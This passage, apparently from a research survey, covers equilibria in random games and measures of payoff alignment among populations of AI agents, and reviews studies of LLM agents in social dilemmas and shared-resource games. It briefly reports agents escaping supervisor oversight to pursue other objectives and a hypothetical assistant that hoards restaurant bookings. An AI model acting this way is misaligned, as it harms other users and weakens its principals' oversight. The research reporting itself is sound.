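| Independent payoffs | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Common interest | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0 |

The more the agents' interests agree, the more likely a given equilibrium is to be worse for all of them than some other outcome. Shared interests create many equilibria, and most of them are worse in this way.

The number of agents has a less regular effect. With independent payoffs and two actions each, the probability is 0.889 for two agents, 0.876 for three and 0.895 for four. It then rises towards 1, reaching at least 0.98 for ten, because a better profile has to be better for every agent. The chance that at least one profile meets this condition is at most (K/(K+1))ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

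Pareto optimality is a weak test for a large group with independent payoffs, because an outcome passes if every alternative would leave at least one agent worse off. The test is strict when the agents' interests coincide. In a common-interest game with ten agents and two actions each, only about 1% of equilibria pass.

### Average payoffs in large groups

Quattropani and Scarsini, in *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs*, study the average payoff instead, in games where many agents have two actions each and payoffs are independent. If payoffs never tie, all the equilibria of a large game have almost the same average payoff. This is because each agent's payoff at an equilibrium is the better of two draws, and the average over many agents varies little. For payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, this average is 2/3, compared with 1/2 at a random profile.

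The best possible average payoff is higher than the average at equilibrium. The probability that a profile's average payoff exceeds x falls like e^(−nI(x)), where the function I depends on the payoff distribution. Since there are 2ⁿ profiles, the best average is close to the x at which I(x) = ln 2. For uniform payoffs this is about 0.815, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both about 1.22. Agents at an equilibrium get roughly half of the possible gain over random play.

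If payoffs can tie, there are exponentially many equilibria, and they need not be equally good. Quattropani and Scarsini analyze the case where every payoff is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In nearly all large games, the best equilibrium gives almost everyone 1, while the worst has an average payoff of 0.227, less than half of the 0.5 that agents would average by choosing at random. The price of anarchy is therefore about 4.4. An agent that gets 0 has no reason to switch if its other action also gives 0, and the worst equilibria consist mostly of agents in this position. If the chance of a 1 is below 29%, the average payoff at the worst equilibrium is close to zero.

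Such equilibria are extremely rare, however. All but a vanishing share of equilibria have an average payoff close to 2/3, so the price of anarchy describes a possible outcome for the agents more than a typical one.

### Weak agreement among many agents

A weak common interest also produces exponentially many equilibria, even without ties. Suppose there are n agents, where n is large, each with two actions and normally distributed private values, and the common term has weight λ. If the private values at a profile average m, the common term raises each agent's payoff from its current action by about λm relative to its other action. From this we can calculate how fast the number of equilibria with average m grows with n. Typical equilibria have the m at which this number grows fastest, and the best and worst equilibria have the values of m at which it stops growing.

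| Average payoff, in standard deviations of a private value | λ = 0 (independent) | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random profile | 0 | 0 |
| Worst pure equilibrium | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Typical pure equilibrium | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| Best pure equilibrium | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Best possible profile | 1.18 | 2.35 |

At λ = 1, the correlation between two agents' payoffs is only about 3/n, but agents in a typical equilibrium get more than twice as much as they would with independent payoffs. The best possible outcome improves just as much, so a typical equilibrium still gives the agents only about half of the optimum. Some equilibria come within 5% of the optimum, and others are worse than any equilibrium of a game with independent payoffs.

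With independent payoffs, a large group's average payoff is almost the same at every equilibrium, if any exist. With a weak common interest, the best equilibrium gives about seven times the average payoff of the worst. Excellent equilibria are an exponentially small share of the total, so agents who stop at the first equilibrium they find will probably get the typical payoff. A different learning process can do better. In fully reciprocal pairwise games, for example, learners with long memories end up with payoffs well above that of the typical equilibrium.

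### Two agents with many actions

When two agents have many actions and normally distributed payoffs, Berg and Weigt find that a typical pure equilibrium pays about the same, to leading order, at every correlation above −1. In standard deviations above the average payoff, it is close to

√(2 ln K).

In a stable outcome, each agent's payoff is roughly the highest of K draws, one for each action available to it, because otherwise the agent would switch to a better action. The correlation ρ between agents' payoffs has a large effect on how many outcomes are stable but little effect on the payoffs in them.

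The best available outcome does depend on ρ. The average of two payoffs with correlation ρ has a standard deviation of √((1+ρ)/2), and the highest of K² such averages is about √(2(1+ρ) ln K). If ρ is negative, this is less than the agents need at an equilibrium, which also shows why pure equilibria disappear. If ρ is positive, it exceeds what they need, and the gap widens as ρ rises. With a hundred actions and independent payoffs, the average payoff is about 2.5 at a typical equilibrium and 2.7 at the best profile. With identical interests, the figures are about 2.75 and 3.85. Agreement therefore raises the best available payoff much more than the payoff at a typical pure equilibrium.

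Berg finds that the typical payoff at a mixed equilibrium is zero in zero-sum games and rises steadily as the agents' interests align, because they can concentrate on pairs of actions that suit them both. These payoffs are still modest. An agent at a typical mixed equilibrium spreads its play over a fixed share of its K actions, so good and bad results largely cancel, and its payoff, measured in standard deviations, shrinks like 1/√K.

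When ρ is above about −0.58, Berg finds exponentially many mixed equilibria whose payoffs exceed the typical equilibrium payoff by any given factor, provided K is large enough. In these equilibria, the agents mostly play a few mutually good pairs of actions. The threshold is well below zero, so even agents with moderately conflicting interests have such equilibria. They are an exponentially small share of all equilibria, but Berg suggests they may matter if the players can choose their equilibrium.

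As agents' interests align, it becomes harder for them to agree on one equilibrium, because the equilibria also become less alike. In a common-interest game, two equilibria picked at random involve nearly unrelated mixtures of actions, so an agent's mixture in one is little help in predicting its mixture in the other.

### Settling on the same equilibrium

Agents benefit from a good equilibrium only if they all play their parts in the same one. If two agents have identical interests and a hundred actions each, their game has about fifty pure equilibria. If each agent picked one at random and played its part, they would match about 2% of the time. Otherwise they would end up with a combination of actions that neither intended, and the payoff would usually be close to that of a random combination.

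Experience doesn't necessarily solve this, even for agents who always play the best reply to the other's last move. Suppose Row is on standard A and Column is on standard B. If both switch at the same time to match the other, Row moves to B and Column moves to A, so they are still mismatched. If they keep doing this, they will get 0 every time, although their interests are identical.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that when two agents have K actions each and their payoffs come from one random potential, for large enough K they enter a loop of two profiles within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. Each profile in the loop combines Row's action from one equilibrium with Column's action from another.

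The loop arises because each agent replies to what the other did one round earlier. Row's moves in odd rounds and Column's moves in even rounds form one chain of replies, and the remaining moves form a second, independent chain. Each chain behaves like agents taking turns, so in a potential game each ends at an equilibrium. With many actions, the two chains almost always reach different equilibria. In each round, Row then plays its action from one equilibrium while Column plays its action from the other, and they swap equilibria in the next round.

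In simulations with three or more agents, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous replies do lead to a pure equilibrium, with probability approaching 1 as the number of actions grows. Both patterns also appeared when payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. They compared this process with softmax policy gradient, a common reinforcement-learning method that gradually shifts an agent's probabilities towards better actions. For three or more agents, the gradual method took much longer to settle but tended to reach equilibria with moderately higher payoffs.

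Random timing lets two agents escape the loop because they don't always update together, but it doesn't help them find the better equilibrium. If each agent in the standards example switches with probability 1/2 in every round, exactly one of them switches half the time, and they then agree. They are equally likely to end on either standard, so chance decides whether each gets 2 or 1.

Agents whose interests only partly agree may also prefer different equilibria. In the game with equilibria that pay (1, 2) and (3, 1), Row prefers the second and Column the first, and if each holds out for its favourite, they may reach neither. This conflict would not arise if everyone ranked the same outcome first, but this is rare when payoffs are unrelated. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* reports that the share of games with such an outcome falls from one in four for two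 players to less than one in a billion for six.

How much the agents disagree about the equilibria depends on how the correlation arises. If Column's payoff is an exact copy of Row's at some profiles, nearly all the equilibria of a large game are at those profiles, so both agents rank them in the same order and only have to coordinate on one. If a common term instead makes the payoffs similar at every profile, the agents can rank the equilibria differently, even with the same correlation ρ.

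Someone who saw only the agents' actions could easily mistake a failure to coordinate for opposed interests. Two agents who keep swapping standards look much like two agents playing matching pennies, since each switch seems to undo the other's. The two cases differ in their payoffs, because agents who fail to coordinate do badly at the same time, while in matching pennies one agent wins whenever the other loses.

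## How correlated the objectives of AI agents are

The theory takes the payoff correlation ρ as given. For AI agents, ρ depends on whom they work for, how developers trained them and what they must share. Researchers have measured how similar language models' preferences and answers are, but even very similar agents can have opposed payoffs. A single average correlation can also obscure which agents are opposed.

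### Similar goals and opposed payoffs

Suppose two copies of one model each try to win the same $1,000 grant for their own client. They have the same goal, but when one succeeds, the other fails. If the grant always goes to one client or the other, the correlation ρ between their payoffs is −1. If both copies instead wanted the grant to go to the neediest applicant, they would rank every outcome the same way and ρ would be 1.

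The value of ρ also depends on which outcomes we count. If each of the two agents wins in a third of the outcomes, and in the remaining third their applications spoil each other and neither gets the grant, ρ is only −0.5. The agents now sometimes lose together, although they disagree as much as before about who should win. With n agents and exactly one winner, each equally likely, ρ is −1/(n−1), the lowest value possible for n agents, so a thousand copies competing for one grant have almost uncorrelated payoffs.

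Scarcity can create conflict between agents even when their principals, the people or organisations they act for, have no dispute with each other. In an example from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, two self-driving cars with identical preferences choose between a motorway and a beach road, and each road is worse if both cars take it.

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beach road |
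|---|---|---|
| Car 1: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Over these four outcomes, ρ is 0.15. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 if only one of them did.

More agents can make scarcity worse. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to harvest apples that regrow only if some are left. Groups of two to four kept the supply going, but groups of five to seven ate everything. Each agent gets all of any apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the rest of the group.

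### Principals and shared training

We can separate the effects of principals and training with a short formula. Let r be the correlation between an agent's payoff and its principal's, and P the correlation between two principals' payoffs. Let D be the correlation between the parts of the two agents' payoffs that depart from what their principals want. If these departures are unrelated to either principal's payoff,

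ρ = r²P + (1 − r²)D.

P is 1 if both agents have the same principal and can be as low as −1 if their principals are rivals. D is probably highest for copies of one model, since they share any bias from training. If two copies work for completely opposed principals, with r = 0.9 and D = 1, then ρ is −0.81 + 0.19 = −0.62.

A shared bias matters more in a large population. Suppose a thousand users have unrelated interests and their agents follow them almost perfectly, with r = 0.99. If the agents are copies that all depart from their users in the same way, they have a common interest that their users don't share, and ρ is 0.02. The common-term weight λ is then about 3.6, which is more than enough for there to be many pure equilibria.

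Sharing a principal doesn't guarantee that agents have the same objectives either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a supervisor that delegates subtasks cannot see everything its agents know or do, so the agents can pursue other objectives. Designers of earlier multi-agent systems assumed that the objectives were aligned.

Principals may also agree on one goal and differ on others. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the governments want to help their own citizens first, the company wants to keep costs down, and the charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest.

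### A weak common interest among a thousand agents

To put numbers on partial agreement of this kind, let each agent's payoff be w times a shared term plus (1−w) times a private one. All the terms are independent, have variance 1 and take new values at every action profile. The shared term contributes w² to the variance of each payoff and to the covariance of any two, so

ρ = w² / (w² + (1−w)²).

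At w = 0.1, the correlation is 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. It is much smaller than the weight because variances depend on the squares of the weights. With a thousand agents, however, converting ρ to λ gives (1+λ)² = 1 + 1,000 × 0.01/0.81 ≈ 13.3, so λ is about 2.65.

| Weight on the shared term (w) | ρ | λ for 10 agents | λ for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.94 |
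| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 30.6 |

For ten agents, a weight of 0.1 makes almost no difference. For a thousand agents with two actions each and normal payoffs, the same weight raises the expected number of pure equilibria from 1 to about 10¹⁹⁷. Agents who best-respond in turn would still take far too long to find one, probably more than 10¹⁰⁰ moves.

### Two rival fleets

Now suppose two companies run 500 agents each. Agents in the same fleet always receive the same payoff, and the other fleet receives the opposite. There are 249,500 pairs within the fleets, with a correlation of 1, and 250,000 pairs between them, with a correlation of −1. The average is

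(249,500 − 250,000) / 499,500 = −1/999.

This is also the correlation between every pair in a thousand-agent zero-sum game without blocs, but the two games are otherwise very different. If an agent in a fleet gains one unit, 499 others also gain one and 500 lose one, whereas without blocs the loss is, on average, spread evenly over the other 999 agents.

The games also differ in how often they have a stable outcome. With two actions per agent, a profile in the fleet game is a pure equilibrium if the first fleet's payoff is higher there than at 500 neighbouring profiles and lower than at the other 500. The expected number of equilibria is about 0.04. Without blocs and with normally distributed payoffs, it is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. These counts assume that agents switch one at a time. If a single controller chose all the actions in each fleet, the fleets would be two players in a zero-sum game with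 2⁵⁰⁰ actions each, and a pure equilibrium would almost never exist.

When one fleet is much larger than the other, the average correlation can suggest a strong common interest even though the small fleet does badly. With 900 agents against 100, it is 0.64. This correctly predicts stability, since the game has about 10¹⁵⁸ pure equilibria on average. At a typical equilibrium, the large fleet does better than at about 90% of all profiles, and the small fleet does worse than at about 90% of them.

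An average correlation is therefore informative only if the agents are roughly interchangeable. Otherwise one needs the correlations within and between groups, or all the pairwise correlations if nobody knows the groups in advance.

### How alike language models are

Studies of language models are mostly evidence about D, because they measure what models prefer or answer when they aren't acting for rival principals. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The rank correlation between two models' preferences over types of question was typically about 0.79. For work tasks grouped by industry, it was around 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs had correlations near zero or slightly negative.

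*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models value outcomes more similarly as they get larger, and suggests that shared training data are a cause. But similar preferences can also make agents' payoffs conflict, as when two agents prefer the same task and only one can have it.

Copies of one model may not have identical preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed. A model can also be inconsistent within a fixed context. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to make the same pairwise choices many times. The models contradicted themselves in ways that no single ranking with random noise could explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better.

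On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it used nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it used only one. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 14B could therefore judge the same dilemma differently. Even models from the same family could have nearly uncorrelated overall rankings, as Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 12B did, with a correlation of just 0.06. Chawla and colleagues also found pairs of models whose overall rankings agreed while some of their underlying rankings conflicted, much as an average over fleets can hide a conflict.

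Models also often make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a benchmark question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared unusual one-word answers and found that a model's closest match came from its own family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with 43 expected by chance. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs of models lean the same way in their opinions across topics, and related models do so more strongly.

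Similar choices are not evidence of similar payoffs. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city. When players were rewarded for matching, copies of one model matched 72% of the time and humans 31%. When they were rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time and humans only 4%. The two players win or lose together in both versions, so their payoffs are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), but their similarity helps them in the first and hurts them in the second.

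### Measuring alignment between agents

Sourbut and colleagues start from payoffs instead. They put each agent's payoffs on a common scale and measure how far they are from the group's average payoff. Their measure, collective alignment, is 1 if all the agents have identical preferences. If payoffs have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, the version they use in experiments works out as

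1 − √((1 − 1/n)(1 − ρ)).

This gives 0.35 for the two cars and 0.007 for the thousand agents with w = 0.1. It gives 0 for both the equal fleets and the zero-sum game without blocs, so it doesn't show whether there are blocs either.

They also measure how aligned each agent is with its principal. They measure capability separately, by how well each agent pursues its own objective and how well the group avoids the losses that self-interest would cause. In simulated games, principals did better as each of these measures rose. Alignment was far easier to estimate from limited observations than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

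Even a very weak common interest could be detected in a large population. With a thousand agents and a payoff correlation of ρ = 0.012, the variance of their total payoff is about 13 times what it would be if their payoffs were independent. A few dozen randomly chosen outcomes would be enough to detect the correlation, whereas detecting it from a single pair of agents would take tens of thousands.

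High alignment doesn't guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game can have collective alignment close to 1 and a single equilibrium that is almost as bad as possible. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs have a correlation of about 0.99, but each agent gains by going just below the other. In the only equilibrium, both name 2 and each gets 2, instead of the 100 each would get if both named 100.

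Willis and colleagues measure this gap between individual and collective interest directly. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents prefer to cooperate when they keep less than 60% of their rewards. Sharing at that level raises ρ from −0.69 to 0.64. In one of their simulations with seven learning agents, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%.

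### Potentialness

Neither ρ nor collective alignment measures whether learning will settle. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, propose a measure of how close a game is to having a potential. They list every switch that a single agent could make, together with its gain, and split the gains into two parts using a method from *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010). One part consists of changes in a single function, as in a potential game. The other only circulates around cycles. If p and h are the sizes of the two parts (the square roots of their sums of squares), the potentialness is

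p / (p + h).

In a game with two agents and two actions each, the circulating part is the average gain around the loop of four profiles. In matching pennies all four gains are 2, so the game has only a circulating part and its potentialness is 0. If the payoffs for tails against heads change from −1 and 1 to 1 and −1, the gains become 2, 2, 0 and 0, with an average of 1. Subtracting that average leaves a remainder of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The circulating part and the remainder both have size 2, so the potentialness is 0.5. If those payoffs are instead 3 and −3, the gains are 2, 2, −2 and −2, which average zero, and the potentialness is 1.

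All three games are zero-sum, with ρ = −1, so the correlation doesn't distinguish them. Splitting a game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part isn't enough for the same reason. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) adds a separate component for games that are strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game.

Bichler and colleagues tested potentialness on small random games with independent payoffs, using a learning rule that gradually favours actions with higher payoffs. Among games with a pure equilibrium, learning rarely settled if potentialness was below 0.4 and usually did if it was above 0.6. Potentialness was very low for all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay, and learning failed to settle. It was higher for ordinary first-price auctions, where learning succeeded. High potentialness doesn't mean that the agents do well,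 since the prisoner's dilemma has a potentialness of 1.

The calculation involves every possible switch, so its cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. The larger games they analysed had three agents with 12 actions each or four with 7. For random games with a common term, one can estimate the result without listing the switches. The potential part accounts for a share of the squared gains of about

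ρ + (1−ρ)K / ((K−1)n),

where K is the number of actions per agent. The common term has a potential of its own and contributes ρ. The private terms contribute little when n is large, because a potential has one number per profile and the agents have n payoffs there.

With independent payoffs and two actions each, this gives a potentialness of 0.33 for ten agents and 0.04 for a thousand, consistent with the decline Bichler and colleagues observed in larger games. With w = 0.1, a thousand agents reach only 0.11. In a very large population, ρ would need to be about 0.31 for a potentialness of 0.4 and about 0.69 for 0.6. These thresholds come from games with few agents and may not carry over. If they do, learning requires a far stronger common interest than the mere existence of a pure equilibrium, except in games with more structure than a common term, such as perfectly reciprocal games played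 in pairs.

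## Where populations of AI agents depart from random games

In most of the random games discussed so far, payoffs have little structure and stay fixed during play. The agents are interchangeable, follow simple learning rules, and can't talk, punish one another or make binding agreements. Real AI agents often don't fit these assumptions. Some differences make a stable outcome more likely, some make it less likely, and several mainly affect how good the outcome is.

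### Games that people design

People design the rules of markets, auctions and network protocols, often with an equilibrium in mind, while a random game has no designer. Pangallo and colleagues reply that any such situation, written in normal form, is still one of the games that a random draw could produce. If real games are typical draws, agents with many actions and opposed interests will rarely settle. Anyone who expects them to settle should be able to name the special property that makes real games atypical.

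The first part of this reply proves little, because a game isn't typical merely because it could be drawn at random. A random draw could also produce a potential game, but the probability of that is zero. The second part is more useful because it gives us something to look for. Ecologists could see that real ecosystems last, so they knew that May's model left something out. Pangallo and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance whether markets or elections are stable in this sense, and there is even less evidence about populations of AI agents.

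Designers also have less control than the objection assumes. All-pay auctions have clear rules, yet learning failed to converge in the ones Bichler and colleagues tested. A system may get users its designers didn't plan for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. A booking system that works well when each person makes one reservation could fail if many people used such an assistant.

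### Congestion games as a test

Congestion games, in which agents share resources such as roads or servers, have a potential function, a structure that random games lack. It guarantees that agents who best-respond one at a time will settle, even though the payoff correlation ρ can be very small. For example, if n agents choose between two identical servers, and the delay on each equals its number of users, the game is a perfectly reciprocal pairwise game and ρ is 1/(n−1).

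A theorem from July 2026 shows what can happen if everyone adjusts at once. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, studied populations so large that no single agent has a noticeable effect. The agents use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that shifts probability away from costly actions. Suppose that the delay on each server is its number of users raised to the power b, and that the rule has a small step size γ. Near an even split, each round multiplies the imbalance between the servers by about

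1 − bγnᵇ/2ᵇ.

If this number is between −1 and 1, the imbalance dies out. If it is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the original imbalance. The even split is therefore unstable if

γ > 2ᵇ⁺¹/(b·nᵇ).

For a thousand agents, the step size has to be below about 0.004 at b = 1 and below 0.000004 at b = 2. At b = 1 and a step size of 0.01, about 99% of the agents use one server in one round and the other in the next. Their average delay is about 986, compared with 500 for an even split. As the step size or the population grows, the average delay approaches 2ᵇ times the lowest possible.

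In this symmetric example, play alternates between two states, so it is unstable but not chaotic. Piliouras and colleagues also give an example with two unequal routes, in which gradient descent, another standard learning method, produces Li–Yorke chaos. As *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) explains, this means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs come arbitrarily close and then drift apart again, infinitely often. In these unstable regimes, the two routes can still have equal average travel times over many rounds, as they would at equilibrium, so an observer who checked only the averages could miss the instability.

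*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) describes an earlier proof that chaos appears with just two agents and two links if costs are high enough and the equilibrium is uneven, but only if both agents start with the same strategy. Copies of one model might well do that. However, variety among agents doesn't reliably prevent complex behaviour in large populations. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which such behaviour persists when agents learn at different rates or adjust their rates over time.

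The step size has to shrink in these examples because delays grow with the population. If server capacity grew too, so that the delay depended only on the share of agents using a server, the same step size would work for any number of agents. Otherwise, as Piliouras and colleagues point out, an agent would need to know how many others there are and how steeply delays rise to choose its step size. A potential guarantees that a stable outcome exists, which is not true of many random games, but agents that all react quickly and at the same time may never reach it.

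### Payoffs that change during play

Payoffs in a random game stay the same however long the agents play, but agents who share a resource can use it up. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, include a simple game of this kind. In each round, each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) of the remaining stock or twice that. If S is what they leave, as a share of the resource's capacity, the stock at the start of the next round is

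S + 2S(1 − S), up to a maximum of 1.

Taking the larger amount always yields twice as much in the current round, so if that round is considered alone, the only stable outcome is for everyone to take the larger amount. This leaves nothing for the next round. If all the agents show restraint, the stock recovers fully every time.

With four agents, one heavy user reduces the stock to 44% of capacity in the long run. The heavy user then gets a ninth of capacity per round, less than the eighth that each agent gets when all show restraint. With two heavy users, the stock dwindles to nothing. In general, more than two thirds of the agents must show restraint for any stock to survive.

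Language models often fail to manage shared resources sustainably. Hammond and colleagues report on GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54% of the time. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents, each with the goal of maintaining its own electricity supply, drew too much from a common reserve, although calculations showed that they could have sustained it.

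Giving agents the power to make rules doesn't necessarily help. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents who shared a fishery write enforceable rules as short programs and vote on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, but voted them down.

### Punishment, mediators and contracts

The equilibrium counts for random games assume that agents play once and can't make promises. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study what changes when agents can punish one another later or commit themselves in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, both agents get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, so that the game lasts five rounds on average, and each agent cooperates until the other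 defects, then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect 2 points per round, or 10 in total. An agent that defects at once gets 3 points in the first round and can expect 4 more from the rest, or 7 in total. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the repeated game, although it isn't in the single game.

Tewolde and colleagues combine known results into a general theorem. Take any equilibrium, pure or mixed, and any action profile that every agent prefers to it. The agents can then get the payoffs of that profile in an equilibrium of a larger game, in which they do one of the following:

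- play repeatedly, with a high enough chance of another round
- change partners but see their partners' full histories
- delegate their choices to a mediator whose plan they know
- sign contracts that commit them to payments.

Every finite game has at least a mixed equilibrium, so these additions can create stable outcomes even in random games with no pure equilibrium. But they don't remove the bad equilibria. For example, defecting in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents therefore have more equilibria to choose from and still need to settle on the same one.

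The theorem doesn't help in a zero-sum game, where no outcome is better for everyone. It also rarely applies to pure equilibria in large groups with independent payoffs, because hardly any profile is better for every agent. Contracts can still help these groups if the agents who gain can compensate those who lose, since the best profile has a much higher average payoff than an equilibrium. But Tewolde and colleagues note that agents often can't transfer payoffs in this way.

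Six language models played four social dilemmas, each with instructions to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulated population has shifted towards the models that earn most.

| | Average over all pairings of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
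| Reputation, full histories | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full histories can support cooperation just as well as contracts can, so the low scores for reputation come from how the models play. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated with someone else than with partners who had no record.

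Repetition helps much less in large, anonymous groups. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies for 20-round games and turn them into code. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't single out a defector. In a simulated population of 512 users who copied those with higher payoffs, selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups, and welfare was low.

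The payoffs explain part of this. In one of the three games, a contribution of 1 to a public good returns 2/n to each player, where n is the size of the group, so a contributor loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The results of Tewolde and colleagues come from games with two or three players, so they may reveal little about cooperation in a population of thousands.

### Agents that don't follow their payoffs

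The learning rules used with random games all respond to payoffs, but language models sometimes barely respond to them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. When the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes. Above 50%, it does best if the pool reaches exactly 120, for example if each player contributes a fair share of 20.

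Four models contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money. Several models correctly identified which choice paid more on average, which depended on the risk, but their contributions hardly changed with it. When a model played with five scripted partners who never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

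The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, by contrast, nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, except for the older GPT-4o. One likely reason is that Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas the basic prompt in the catastrophe game stated no goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk.

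Roles can also matter more than payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each with two actions. The payoffs favoured pollution in 12 of the 53 scenarios. Agents given descriptions of their characters almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs of all 16 outcomes. Without these descriptions, and with the payoffs visible, two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90% of runs, but the other two models didn't. All four models had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may follow payoffs more closely.

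Rescaling the payoffs in a game can change how LLM agents behave, even though it leaves every best response and the payoff correlation ρ unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by each of ten factors. Cooperation varied with the scale, while ρ stayed at about −0.69.

Agents with fixed habits tend to make play more stable than the theory predicts, because they don't react to one another. Strongly biased agents had the same effect in Chan and Galla's pairwise games. But if agents follow habits or roles, the number of equilibria in the stated payoffs is little help in predicting where play will settle. The relevant payoffs are the ones the agents act on, which depend partly on the prompt.

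A population can also adapt when its members don't, because users replace agents that earn less. In the catastrophe game, a player who contributes less than the others in its group always earns more than they do, unless the group loses everything. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of one group of six, imitation therefore favoured the model that contributed least. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups of six, it favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. In that larger population, agents in successful groups could do better than agents in groups that failed. This result is consistent with that of Willis and colleagues, who increased the size of the groups rather than the number of groups.

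### Communication and conventions

Communication helps most when agents' interests agree. Hammond and colleagues point out that if all the agents want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none has a reason to lie. If their interests clash, an announcement may be deceptive. Letting agents communicate should therefore make a good outcome much more likely when ρ is near 1, but may change little when ρ is strongly negative.

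Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they have no time to talk. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training.

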